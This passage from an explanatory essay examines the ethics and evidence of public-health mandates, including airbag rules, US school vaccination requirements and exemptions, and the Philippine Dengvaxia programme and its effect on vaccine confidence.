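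Much of that disagreement comes from the value placed on a life. Evans used NHTSA's figure for the economic loss from a death, just under $1 million, most of it lost work at the office and at home. That figure leaves out what people would pay to stay alive. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) reviewed all the agency's vehicle safety standards from 1968 to 2019. It estimated their benefits at $3.7 trillion counting economic losses alone and $17.3 trillion including lost quality of life, against costs of just over $1 trillion. If including quality of life raised the benefits of airbags by the same factor of nearly five, the driver's bag would have been well worth its price in 2003, but the passenger's bag still would not. That scaling is rough, and airbag prices have changed since. The economic case for the mandate was weakest on the passenger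 side, where nearly all the children died.

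## School vaccination requirements

School vaccination requirements apply to parents, unlike airbag rules, which apply to car makers. In the United States, the states set these requirements, not the federal government. According to *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organisation KFF, all 50 states and the District of Columbia require some vaccines for school but differ widely in how they grant exemptions.

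### What Jacobson allowed

In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. State law let local boards do this when they thought public health required it, and set a five-dollar fine for adults who refused. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused. He said a childhood vaccination had made him seriously ill, and he offered to prove that the vaccine sometimes injured people, but the trial court would not hear the evidence. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two.

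Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that constitutional liberty does not exempt people from every restraint, and that a community may defend itself against an epidemic. He accepted that some doctors doubted the vaccine, but thought the legislature, not a court or jury, should choose between medical opinions. The ruling therefore left the risk threshold to elected lawmakers and the boards they empowered. Judges would intervene only in exceptional cases, for example if a measure had no real connection with public health, went far beyond what safety required, or forced vaccination on someone whose health made it cruel.

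The ruling was narrower than people on both sides often assume. Jacobson faced a fine, and the court did not approve vaccinating anyone by force. It did not consider religious objections, because it did not apply the First Amendment's protection of religious exercise to the states until 1940. It also did not rule on school vaccination requirements until *Zucht v. King* (1922), when it let San Antonio exclude an unvaccinated girl from school although the city had no outbreak.

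Such deference also protects bad decisions. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the court cited *Jacobson* when it allowed Virginia to sterilise a woman against her will.

### Exemptions

Every state excuses children whose health makes a vaccine dangerous. Most also excuse families with religious objections, and a smaller group accepts personal or philosophical ones. Procedures also vary. Some states require only a parent's signature on a form, while others require a notary's stamp or a session with a health worker. Saad Omer and colleagues compared states up to 2004 and found about 50 per cent more whooping cough in those that granted exemptions easily. Those states may differ in other ways, so easy exemptions may not explain the whole gap.

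A few states allow only medical exemptions. California passed a law ending nonmedical exemptions in 2015, New York and Maine did so in 2019, and Connecticut did in 2021. Mississippi also allowed only medical exemptions until 2023, when a federal judge ordered it to accept religious objections.

### Why one family's refusal affects others

Let R be the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a fraction p of the population is immune, only the remaining 1 − p can catch the disease, so each case leads to R × (1 − p) new ones. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, which happens when p is greater than the herd-immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R.

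Measles is among the most contagious diseases, with R usually estimated at 12 to 18, so the herd immunity threshold is between 91.7 and 94.4 per cent. Two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine protect about 97 per cent of the people who get them, so 94.5 to 97.4 per cent of people need vaccinating to reach that threshold. Health officials usually aim for 95 per cent, near the bottom of that range.

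| Two-dose coverage | Share immune | New cases per case if R = 12 | New cases per case if R = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 94.1% | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| 95% | 92.2% | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| 92% | 89.2% | 1.29 | 1.94 |

Harm rises faster than vaccine refusal. When each case produces r new ones and r is below 1, an imported case leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) cases, including itself. With R at 12, that average is between three and four cases at 97 per cent vaccination coverage and about 17 at 95 per cent. At 92 per cent, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of people to infect.

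The formula also assumes that everyone mixes evenly, but unvaccinated families tend to live near each other and use the same schools. Suppose 90 per cent of a state's children attend schools with 99 per cent coverage and the rest attend schools with 59 per cent. The state average would be 95 per cent, but each case in the second group would infect about five classmates.

Refusing vaccination puts other people at risk, including babies too young for the first dose, people whose immune systems cannot respond to the vaccine, and the 3% of vaccinated people for whom it did not work. None of them chose this risk, so refusal falls under Mill's harm principle.

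The philosopher Justin Bernstein objects that a single refusal makes almost no difference while coverage is high, because an outbreak requires many refusals and no one family causes it. In *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, Verweij and Pierik (2026) concede that the link between one refusal and one outbreak is weak, but they add up several smaller harms. Parents who refuse leave their own child exposed and accept a chance that the child will infect others. They also open a permanent gap in the group's protection and show their neighbours that opting out is easy and seems to have no consequences. Verweij and Pierik think this example to neighbours is among the most important harms, because protection collapses if enough people follow it.

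At 97 per cent coverage one more refusal adds very little risk, as Bernstein argues, but at 95 per cent it adds more. The case for coercion is therefore stronger where coverage has already slipped. Verweij and Pierik hold a similar view, since they abandon Mill's sharp line between conduct that affects others and conduct that does not, and instead judge a measure by whether it is proportionate.

Another critic, Lucie White, thinks this would justify too much. If obesity uses up scarce hospital care, the state could claim to prevent harm to others by policing what people eat. Verweij and Pierik reply that the route from one person's diet to another's lost treatment is long and uncertain, and that policing diets would mean monitoring private lives for decades, while a vaccine requirement means a few injections that a school can check once. The reply works well against compulsory diets, but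 it relies on governments to judge how direct and certain a harm is and how intrusive a policy would be, which they do not always do well.

### Whether requirements raise coverage

*Mandatory Vaccination in Europe*, by Olivia Vaz and colleagues, compared 29 European countries. Measles vaccination was nearly four percentage points higher in countries that required it, and whooping cough vaccination was about two points higher. Countries with larger fines had higher coverage. Requirements were associated with less measles only where they allowed no exemptions except medical ones, and there the rate was about 86 per cent lower.

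Those are comparisons between countries at one period, and countries with requirements differ from the others in ways besides their laws. Many are former communist states with a long tradition of compulsory vaccination. Sweden reaches about 97 per cent coverage without compulsion. Comparisons over time within one place are more convincing.

After a measles outbreak that started at Disneyland in December 2014, California abolished personal-belief exemptions, including religious ones, from the 2016 school year. The share of kindergartners who had all required vaccines rose from 90.4 per cent in 2014–15 to 95.6 per cent in 2016–17. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because schools were also restricting "conditional" admission, which lets children start school before they have caught up on missing doses.

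Sindiso Nyathi and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing California with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states whose combined earlier coverage had tracked California's. Relative to this control, MMR coverage rose by 3.3 percentage points and non-medical exemptions fell by 2.4. Coverage rose most in counties where it had been lowest. Medical exemptions rose by 0.4 points because some parents found doctors willing to sign them, and in 2019 California passed a law letting state officials review those doctors' decisions. The comparison does not remove the effect of the crackdown on conditional admission, so the exemption law alone probably raised coverage by somewhat less than 3.3 points.

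Italy's 2017 law raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from four to ten. Nurseries and kindergartens had to turn away unvaccinated children, and parents of older unvaccinated children faced fines of up to €500. *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2019) cites an early evaluation in which MMR coverage among two-year-olds rose by 4.4 percentage points between 2016 and 2017. The book also follows one group of children, of whom 87.2 per cent had had a first dose at age two and 92.2 per cent a year later. This second comparison overstates the law's effect, because some parents who were late would have had their children vaccinated by age three anyway.

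The populist government that took office in 2018 suspended enforcement for a year, but coverage kept rising and reached about 94 per cent in 2019. Publicity probably contributed to the increase. The evaluators credited the law together with the communication campaign and the media attention.

France increased the number of compulsory vaccines from three to eleven for children born from January 2018, which let researchers compare children born just before and just after the cut-off. Daniel Lévy-Bruhl and colleagues found that uptake of the combined infant vaccine, part of which was already compulsory, rose from 93 to 99 per cent at seven months. Uptake of the first dose against meningitis C rose from 39 to 76 per cent, but doctors had only begun giving that dose to young infants in 2017, so uptake would have risen anyway.

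The evidence on confidence is more limited. In a global survey analysis, Alexandre de Figueiredo and colleagues found that the share of French adults who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe rose from 22 per cent in November 2018 to 30 per cent in December 2019. In Poland, which has required childhood vaccination for decades, the same measure fell from 64 to 53 per cent. The French figures start after the law took effect, so they cannot show how it affected confidence, but they do not fit the prediction that compulsion would quickly make a sceptical country more sceptical. Poland's decline shows that confidence can fall even under a long-standing requirement.

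The requirements studied so far have raised coverage by a few percentage points, which would be a modest result for most health policies but can determine whether a measles outbreak dies out.

### The United States in late 2026

National coverage, by contrast, has fallen. ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of kindergartners had the MMR vaccine in 2019–20 and 92 per cent in 2025–26, leaving nearly 300,000 unprotected that year. Exemptions covered 3.6 per cent of kindergartners in 2024–25. PBS News' *U.S. school vaccination rates inch down again as exemptions reach record high* (2026) reports that exemptions set a record the next year, the fourth in a row, and that the vast majority were non-medical.

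Measles cases have since risen. The United States used to average about 180 a year, mostly linked to infections from abroad, and had fewer than 300 in 2024. In 2026 it had recorded 5,412 cases and 10 deaths by 17 November. That day, the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the elimination status the country had held since 2000. A country loses this status when one strain circulates for 12 months or more. Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reports that Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs on the same day.

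New York shows both how much exemptions matter and the limits of a strict law. Lewis (2026), in *NY's back-to-school vaccine requirements are airtight, at least for now*, reports that more than 97 per cent of the state's kindergartners had their MMR shots in 2025–26. The state still had to declare a measles emergency. High average coverage among kindergartners does not rule out clusters of low coverage or gaps among toddlers and adults.

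Most of the recent changes in state policy have made non-medical exemptions easier to get, according to KFF. In January 2025 West Virginia's governor told officials to accept religious objections, which state law did not provide for, and this led to a long court dispute. More states are also separating their rules from federal vaccine advice because the Trump administration has moved away from the long-standing childhood schedule.

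Florida has tried to go furthest. In September 2025, Surgeon General Joseph Ladapo and Governor Ron DeSantis announced a plan to end every school vaccine requirement in the state. The legislature would have had to repeal most of them, and Republicans in the state House blocked the attempt, according to Techdirt's *FL House GOP Roadblocks DeSantis’ Childhood Vaccine Requirements Repeal* (2026).

Ladapo then turned to the requirements his department could change by itself. Florida's statute lists measles, polio and several other diseases, but the department had added some requirements by rule. In August 2026 it proposed dropping four of these: hepatitis B, chickenpox, Hib (a bacterium that can cause meningitis) and pneumococcal disease (Sheridan, 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*). The plan also included an exemption for moral and ethical beliefs,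 but the department had removed it by October, according to *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration’s proposed vax rule* (Sexton, 2026).

The Florida Academy of Family Physicians and others challenged the proposal, arguing that the administration skipped required steps and exceeded its authority (Sexton, 2026, *Proposed school, daycare vaccine changes challenged in administrative court*). Car insurers stopped the withdrawal of the airbag rule in a similar way, by attacking how the agency had reached its decision. The hearing on the physicians' challenge was set for 14–18 December (WUSF, 2026, *Hearing for physicians' challenge to end vaccine requirements set for Dec. 14-18*), so all the requirements were still in force in early December. The judge agreed to move quickly, and the proposed vaccine rule could take effect before DeSantis leaves office on 5 January.

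The dispute in federal court is about religion. Under *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a law that burdens religious practice usually survives if it is "neutral and generally applicable". Objectors argue that a vaccination requirement fails this test if it allows medical exemptions but not religious ones. States reply that medical exemptions serve the law's purpose of protecting health because they spare children whom the vaccine would injure, while exempting healthy children works against that purpose.

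The main case concerns Amish schools in New York. Curtis (2026), in *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that the state fined three schoolhouses that only Amish children attend a total of $118,000 in 2022. The Amish lost in two courts. The Supreme Court then told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of a 2025 ruling that let parents withdraw children from certain lessons on religious grounds. The appeals court reached a similar result after reconsidering, and Wooten (2026), in *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case*, reported in October that the dispute could return to the Supreme Court.

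On 3 December 2026 the Supreme Court refused a Maine father's request to have his son admitted to eighth grade without the required vaccines. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) notes that Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted it. The father had conceded that Maine may require vaccination in general. Because this was an emergency request, the refusal leaves the state's power in place without settling the constitutional question. Maine's law has unusually clear public support, since about seven in ten voters backed it in a 2020 referendum.

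### The seat belt argument

Giubilini and Savulescu argue that anyone who accepts compulsory seat belts should also accept coercive vaccination. They acknowledge at the outset that if a state vaccinates millions of children, a few will suffer serious side effects, and some of those children would have stayed healthy without the vaccine. Defenders of vaccination often avoid this fact.

Like vaccines, seat belts can injure the people they are meant to protect. They can tear the bowel in a crash and, rarely, trap someone in a burning or sinking car. Governments still require them because they are far more likely to help than to hurt. Adults may object that the risk is theirs to take, but a small child cannot make that choice, so someone must decide in the child's interest. By this argument, if the state may overrule a parent who will not buckle up a child, it may also overrule one who refuses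 a vaccine with similarly favourable odds.

The measles vaccine is much safer than the disease. Giubilini and Savulescu report that the MMR vaccine causes a fever-related seizure in about 1 in 1,000 doses and a rash of bruise-like spots in 1 in 24,000, and that measles causes both more often. In rich countries, measles kills about 1 in 5,000 infected people and causes brain inflammation in 1 in 1,000 to 2,000. The death rate in the United States in 2026 was higher, at one for every 541 recorded cases, although many mild cases go unrecorded because doctors never see them.

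These figures compare a vaccinated child with an infected one, but a parent is choosing between a vaccinated child and an unvaccinated one who may never be exposed to the virus. When the country had 180 cases a year, an unvaccinated child surrounded by vaccinated neighbours ran very little risk. The child's own interest is then a weaker reason for compulsion, and the argument depends more on protecting others. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that the child still gains over a lifetime, because coverage can drop suddenly and people travel, and the American figures since 2024 support them.

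They also limit their conclusion to diseases that pose a serious risk. It no longer applies if enough parents vaccinate voluntarily, because the state should use the least restrictive means that works.

#### A belt comes off and an injection does not

Many people feel that an injection violates the body in a way that a seat belt does not. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that future vaccines may come as skin patches, that a vaccine protects the body from a worse invasion, and that a child's interests or the public's can outweigh bodily integrity.

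Vaccine patches don't address the worry about permanence, which is about what the vaccine does inside the body, however it gets there. A driver who comes to distrust seat belts can stop wearing one, but a vaccinated person cannot undo the vaccination.

The form of the penalty provides a better answer. No one is injected by force under American school requirements. Jacobson could pay five dollars, and the father in Maine is paying for remote lessons. That is still coercion, at least on the account that Verweij and Pierik adopt from the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, in which a policy coerces people when it threatens something they are entitled to, such as a child's schooling. But a parent who can refuse and accept a penalty keeps a kind of control that a forced injection would remove, and the objection weakens as the penalty gets lighter. It is strongest for poor families who cannot teach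 a child at home.

#### Belts mainly protect the wearer

Giubilini and Savulescu welcome this difference because an unvaccinated child endangers other people more than a child not wearing a seat belt does. They add that seat belts protect others too. In one study of more than 100,000 crashes, people in front seats were about five times as likely to die if the passengers behind them were unbelted.

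Preventing classroom outbreaks justifies requiring the measles vaccine, but not every vaccine on a school list. Tetanus does not spread from person to person, so requiring that vaccine is purely paternalistic, like requiring seat belts. Hepatitis B spreads through blood and sex, and classmates seldom give it to one another. States need a different argument for requiring these two vaccines, such as the child's own interest or the convenience of vaccinating everyone while they are still in school. Florida's proposal to keep the measles requirement and drop hepatitis B would therefore be easier to defend than its original plan to end every requirement. The same reasoning gives much weaker support for dropping Hib and chickenpox, because both pass between children.

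Verweij and Pierik suggest making only the most important vaccines compulsory. This would leave parents some choice and give paediatricians a reason to talk with them about the rest, though they admit that dividing vaccines into compulsory and optional ones brings complications.

#### The state causes the side effect

When a legally required vaccine injures a healthy child, the state has helped to cause the injury, whereas a seat belt injures someone only in a crash that was already happening. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that a government with a duty to protect people from infection has no reasonable alternative, so it does not deserve blame when a rare side effect occurs. It may still owe compensation, in fairness to someone who took a risk that also benefited others. The argument is sound if that duty exists, but a person who thinks the state may never impose a medical risk would deny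 that it does.

Smith and Silva address this opponent more directly in *Vaccine risk vs. vaccine mandates*. They were writing about COVID-19 vaccines, but their reasoning is general. A government that declines to require a vaccine also exposes people to risk from the disease, and many of them cannot avoid that risk on their own. Smith and Silva suspect that people judge harms from action more harshly than equal harms from inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Experiments on vaccination decisions have repeatedly found this bias.

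They add that a ban on imposing any risk would stop governments from doing almost anything. It would rule out seat belt laws and adding fluoride to tap water, which protects teeth but can also mark them. About 23 per cent of Americans aged 6 to 49 had such marks around 2000.

Calling the preference a bias assumes that harming and failing to prevent harm are morally equivalent, and many philosophers think they are not. Smith and Silva say only that nobody should take a moral difference for granted. They accept that someone could object to compulsory medical treatment and not to risk in general, and they do not answer that objection. So they refute the claim that a side effect alone rules out a mandate, but they do not show that any given mandate is right.

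The airbag is a closer parallel to a vaccine injury, because in both cases the product the state required caused the harm. The airbag rule survived because regulators counted the deaths, warned parents and changed the tests. Something similar happened with polio. After 1979, the only polio caught in the United States came from the oral vaccine, which paralysed eight or nine people a year. An injected vaccine that could not cause the disease already existed, but the country did not switch to it completely until 2000.

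The oral vaccine had advantages, including better protection against spread, and early in that period imported polio was a real threat. By the 1990s the balance of risks and benefits had shifted, but the official schedule was slow to change. A state that compels people to take a risk has a stronger duty to keep checking whether the risk is still necessary than one that makes it optional. That duty also includes compensating people who are injured. Since 1988 a federal program funded by a tax on each dose has paid people injured by routine childhood vaccines without requiring them to prove fault.

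### Whether compulsion breeds distrust

Steven Kraaijeveld, another of Verweij and Pierik's critics, argues that making vaccination compulsory may cause distrust and could lead to worse health. Verweij and Pierik reply that committed opponents already reject vaccination, so a law may make them louder but will not change their minds. They also argue that parents who vaccinate routinely have no reason to start doubting vaccines just because the state gives other people less room to refuse.

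Some hesitant parents may resent the pressure of a mandate, but others may take it as a sign that the disease is a real danger. Verweij and Pierik point out that a voluntary programme sends a signal too, by implying that refusing is a reasonable choice. They conclude that a mandate would have mixed effects on trust, with no clear reason to expect the bad ones to outweigh the good.

They also think governments are wrong to try to raise trust directly. An agency should try to deserve trust by being competent, open about how it decides, and responsive to people's worries. Being trustworthy also means not letting down the majority who already rely on the programme to prevent outbreaks, which may require compulsion if coverage falls too far.

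One proposal for the Netherlands would set a minimum level of vaccination coverage in law and introduce a requirement, for example for access to day care, only if coverage fell below it. Citizens would know the threshold and the penalty in advance, so a minister would find it harder to impose or drop the requirement for political reasons.

The reply rests on a prediction of how people will react, with little measurement to support it. Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm tested the hesitant group in Germany with an online game about two invented vaccines. When the first was compulsory, players with a negative attitude to vaccination chose the second, voluntary one about 39 per cent less often. This crowding out could cancel a mandate's gains in the invented country, although the players risked only points.

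Italy's 2017 law left the vaccines against pneumococcal disease and meningitis C voluntary, so their uptake offers a test of whether mandates make parents resentful enough to refuse other vaccines. Coverage of both rose by two or three percentage points in the first year. If some parents refused them out of resentment, more parents newly accepted them, perhaps because they were at the clinic anyway. Verweij and Pierik say the long-term effects are unknown, and a year or two of rising coverage is too little to establish them.

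Lewis reports that only 89 per cent of two-year-olds in New York City had received a first MMR dose, down from 93 per cent in 2024, although kindergarten coverage across the state was above 97 per cent. Arturo Brito, who runs a children's health charity in the city, says confusing federal messages have made parents of young children hesitate. The school requirement is unlikely to have caused the fall, since it has not changed since 2019. But a strict requirement can keep kindergarten coverage high while parents' confidence drops, so officials who want to know whether people trust vaccines have to look at how many parents vaccinate their children before the law requires it.

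## The dengue vaccination programme in the Philippines

In April 2016 the Philippine government began offering a new dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, to about a million schoolchildren. The programme was not a legal mandate. In *Implementation of School-Based Dengue Vaccination Program* (2016), the Department of Education (DepEd) told schools to obtain a parent's consent and not to punish children who refused. The programme still raises the central problem of a mandate, because officials accepted a risk on behalf of a population and few parents could have judged that risk for themselves. Confidence in vaccines of every kind then fell sharply.

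### From licence to suspension

Dengue is a mosquito-borne virus that kills about 20,000 people a year worldwide. Sanofi Pasteur, the vaccine division of the French drug company Sanofi, obtained the first licences for the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia in December 2015. That month, President Benigno Aquino's government agreed to buy three million doses. Scientific American's *How the World's First Dengue Vaccination Drive Ended in Disaster* puts the price at 3 billion pesos ($57.5 million), more than the whole national vaccination programme cost that year. Dengue killed about 750 Filipinos a year and was not among the country's ten leading causes of death.

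In March 2016 Antonio and Leonila Dans, clinical epidemiologists at the University of the Philippines, joined other doctors in a warning letter to the health secretary, Janette Garin. In the third year of Sanofi's Asian trial, vaccinated children aged two to five had been seven times as likely as unvaccinated ones to be hospitalised with dengue. Sanofi had sought a licence only for people aged nine and over, for whom the vaccine looked safer on average. The doctors thought the data did not rule out harm to some older children too, and suggested waiting for a rival vaccine.

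Advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) were less worried. In a briefing paper that month, they described harm to some children as a "theoretical possibility" that needed more research, and supported using the vaccine where dengue was common. The programme started the next month, weeks before a presidential election, although new medical products usually took three to five years to enter the national programme. When Dans and Dans took their warning to the press and to Facebook, Garin replied that medical practitioners who spread "misinformation" would be responsible for every dengue death the vaccine could have prevented.

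Rodrigo Duterte's government, which took office in June 2016, continued the programme and extended it to Cebu. At the end of November 2017, Sanofi announced that people who had never had dengue should not receive the vaccine. GMA News' *DepEd to monitor children who received Dengvaxia vaccine* reports that the new health secretary, Francisco Duque, then stopped the programme and the drug regulator halted sales.

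By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one of the three recommended doses. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* (Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 420,000 had received one dose, 49,000 two and 370,000 all three. Parents carried photographs of dead children into a Senate hearing in February 2018. In 2019 the justice department found grounds to charge Garin, other officials and Sanofi employees with reckless imprudence resulting in homicide, and the cases continued for years.

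### How a vaccine can make dengue worse

Dengue comes in four types. A first infection is usually mild, but a second infection with a different type is much more likely to be severe. Third and fourth infections are rarely severe.

In the 1970s Scott Halstead, an American doctor who had studied dengue in Bangkok for the US Army, proposed an explanation called antibody-dependent enhancement. Antibodies from the first infection stick to the new type of virus but fail to disable it. They then carry it to macrophages, immune cells that normally swallow and digest viruses, and the virus multiplies inside them.

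Dengvaxia seems to act like an infection without symptoms. If a child has had dengue once, the vaccine takes the place of the dangerous second infection, and the next real infection behaves like a mild third. If a child has never had dengue, the vaccine takes the place of the first infection, so the first real one behaves like a dangerous second.

A long-running study of Nicaraguan children supports Halstead's mechanism. Eva Harris and her colleagues found that children with an intermediate level of dengue antibodies had nearly eight times the risk of the most dangerous forms of the disease. At very low levels, there are too few antibodies to carry much virus into the cells, and at high levels the antibodies disable the virus. Sanofi's global medical head, Su-Peing Ng, objected that nobody had demonstrated the mechanism in people, and other researchers put more weight on the type of virus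 or on other immune cells. Whether never-infected children did worse after vaccination matters more for policy than this dispute.

### What the trials showed

The main trials covered more than 30,000 children in ten countries, but researchers took blood before vaccination from only 13 per cent of them, according to WHO's *Dengue vaccine* (2018), so they did not know which of the others had already had dengue. The small sample showed no danger at the licensed ages. *Deliberations of the SAGE working group on the use of CYD-tetravalent dengue*, the WHO advisers' account of their decisions by Wilder-Smith, Hombach and colleagues, reports that 1.8 per cent of vaccinated and 2.0 per cent of unvaccinated children aged 9 to 16 who were previously uninfected went to hospital with dengue.

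Sanofi and scientists at the University of Pittsburgh then developed a blood test that could usually distinguish past dengue from the effects of the vaccine. They ran it on samples taken from every participant a month after the third dose to estimate who had been infected before the first dose. Sridhar and colleagues (2018) published the re-analysis, which Sanofi funded, in *Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy*. The table gives the share of children aged 9 to 16 who went to hospital with dengue within five years.

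| Before vaccination | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Effect per 1,000 vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previously infected | 0.38% | 1.88% | 15.0 fewer |
| Never infected | 1.57% | 1.09% | 4.8 more |

The vaccine's overall effect depends on p, the share of children who have already had dengue. If p is 70 per cent, vaccinating 1,000 children prevents 10.5 hospitalisations among the 700 previously infected and causes 1.4 among the other 300. In general, the vaccine prevents 15.0 × p hospitalisations per 1,000 children and causes 4.8 × (1 − p). It prevents more than it causes when p is above 4.8/19.8, or about 24 per cent.

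| Previously infected | Prevented per 1,000 | Caused per 1,000 | Net prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 70% | 10.5 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| 80% | 12.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

The break-even point is higher when only severe dengue is counted. The advisers' figures imply that the vaccine prevents about 4.0 severe cases per 1,000 previously infected children and causes 2.3 per 1,000 of the others, so it prevents as many severe cases as it causes when about 37 per cent of children have been infected before.

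The estimate of harm is much less certain than the estimate of benefit. Among never-infected children aged 9 to 16, vaccination multiplied the risk of hospitalisation by 1.41, but the confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 2.68, so chance could explain the increase. When younger children are included, the estimate is 1.75 and the whole interval is above 1. Sanofi had no commercial reason to find this harm, and Halstead's theory had predicted it.

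For the Philippines, Flasche and colleagues assumed that 85 per cent of the vaccinated children had already had dengue. At the trial rates, the programme would prevent about 18 hospitalisations and 10 severe cases for each one it caused. But they assumed that one dose works as well as three, and half the children had received only one. *Effect of single-dose, live, attenuated dengue vaccine in children*, a follow-up of children in Cebu, found no detectable protection against confirmed dengue over three years. In that time, 84 of 1,790 vaccinated children and 51 of 1,206 unvaccinated children had confirmed dengue. The study counted mostly milder illness, so one dose may still have kept some children out of hospital, but the 18-to-1 ratio is probably too favourable.

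About 125,000 of the vaccinated children had probably never had dengue, and they faced the added risk. Even if the programme produced a net gain, it broke the rule that no group should be made worse off.

### From a population threshold to a test for each child

In July 2016 the WHO advised countries to consider Dengvaxia where about 70 per cent or more of the target age group had already had dengue, and not to use it where the share was below 50 per cent. All eight modelling groups that had studied the question assumed that the vaccine endangered the youngest children because they had never been infected. The WHO's advisers therefore knew that it might also harm older children who had never had dengue, and accepted that risk where the average benefit was large.

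They reasoned partly that nearly everyone in places with a lot of dengue eventually catches it twice. If so, vaccinating a never-infected child brings forward the period of greatest danger without adding to the lifetime risk. Five years of trial data cannot confirm this, and Wilder-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that bringing forward a potentially fatal disease matters ethically even if the model is right.

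The Philippine regions probably met the threshold, since estimates put past infection there at 80 to 85 per cent. Eagle News' *DOH welcome WHO position paper on dengue vaccine* (2016) reports that the health department described the WHO's advice as consistent with its programme. By then the department had given 489,003 children a first dose.

The new data showed that the 2016 threshold was still far above the break-even point, so the old advice would still have produced a net gain, but the advisers changed it anyway. They considered raising the threshold to 80 per cent, at which vaccinating a million children would prevent about 12,000 hospitalisations and cause 1,000. The alternative was to test each child's blood and vaccinate only those who had already had dengue.

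The strongest reason for testing children before vaccination was that a blood test could identify most of those Dengvaxia was likely to harm, so a duty to do no harm arguably requires testing. By contrast, the rotavirus vaccine, which protects babies against severe diarrhoea, very occasionally causes a bowel obstruction, but nobody can predict which baby will suffer it. A higher threshold for past infection would also have been hard to apply. Even at the trial sites, chosen for their high rates of dengue, only about 76 per cent of children aged 9 to 12 had been infected, and rates varied widely over short distances.

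Testing also had drawbacks. Laboratories could test for past infection, but no quick test had been validated for use in a vaccination campaign, and waiting for one would leave previously infected children unprotected. An imperfect test would also miss some never-infected children, who would then be vaccinated. Where 80 per cent of children have had dengue, vaccinating without a test puts the other 20 per cent at risk. A test that correctly identifies 80 per cent of the never-infected would reduce that to 4 per cent of all children, and one that identifies 98 per cent would reduce it to 0.4 per cent. The advisers found no agreed rule for how many prevented cases justify causing one.

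The WHO's advisers also worried about trust. Some vaccinated children would develop severe dengue under any mass programme, and parents who could not know whether their child had been infected before vaccination might turn against other vaccines as well. In April 2018 the advisers recommended testing for past infection before vaccination, and the WHO adopted their advice in its position paper that September. Testing made the benefits of a mass programme harder to obtain. Fortune later reported that Sanofi was struggling to sell the vaccine anywhere.

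### Vaccine confidence, measles and polio

*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compares national surveys from 2015 and 2018. The share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93 to 32 per cent. Strong agreement fell from 82 to 21 per cent for vaccine safety and from 82 to 22 per cent for effectiveness. The 2018 survey had 1,500 participants, so sampling error cannot explain falls of this size.

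These figures count only the most confident answer, and many people may have moved to milder agreement. The Vaccine Confidence Project's *The Philippines* reports that 98 per cent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that vaccines are safe in 2015, and 83 per cent still did in 2022. Agreement that children need vaccines fell further, from 99 to 71 per cent. Surveys three years apart also cannot isolate the effect of one event. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* reports that confidence fell sharply over the same period in Indonesia, where clinics sold Dengvaxia only privately, and that it had partly recovered in the Philippines by 2019.

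Interviews and discussion groups link the loss of trust to the programme more directly. Valido, Laksanawati and Utarini (2018), in *Acceptability of the dengue vaccination among parents in urban poor communities*, interviewed parents in Quezon City just before the suspension and held discussion groups a month after it. Parents in the groups regretted taking part in the programme and trusted public health institutions less. The groups had 41 participants, too few to show how common these reactions were.

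Measles and polio outbreaks followed. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of caregivers in Cavite province, attributes them to the fall in vaccination after the scare. The scare probably made the measles outbreak worse, but routine coverage had been falling for years before Sanofi's announcement. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery* also describes shortages of health workers and logistical problems. Most of the polio cases from 2019 onwards came from a type 2 strain descended from the oral vaccine. Young children had little protection against it because countries had removed type 2 from that vaccine in 2016. How much the scare contributed to either outbreak is unknown.

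### Why trust fell so far

The risk from the vaccine was real, but it cannot by itself explain the reaction. Brazil also ran a public programme, in the state of Paraná, which used about 500,000 doses. Larson and colleagues observe that some other countries simply adjusted their guidance after Sanofi's announcement, while the Philippines saw outrage and the public shaming of officials and scientists.

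Larson told VOA that the affair gave politicians a chance to attack the previous government. This is plausible, although Duterte's officials had run the programme for over a year and given most of the later doses. Critics of the programme think Larson and colleagues have cause and effect reversed, and that people were outraged because officials had already lost their trust by rushing and dismissing warnings. Hartigan-Go was a health official when the programme began. The surveys cannot show whether the loss of trust or the outrage came first, because none took place between the launch and the announcement.

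News reports made matters worse by treating deaths after vaccination as deaths caused by vaccination. By September 2018 the health department had counted 154 deaths among the vaccinated children, and tests or clinical signs linked 19 of them to dengue. Flasche and colleagues estimated that over five years the vaccine would cause about 28 per cent of severe dengue cases in vaccinated children. Another 51 per cent would occur in children it had failed to protect, and the rest would have happened anyway. They expected few of the vaccine-caused cases in the first two and a half years, so the vaccine had probably caused only a small share of the 19 deaths. But doctors could not determine which ones, and any grieving parent could reasonably suspect the vaccine.

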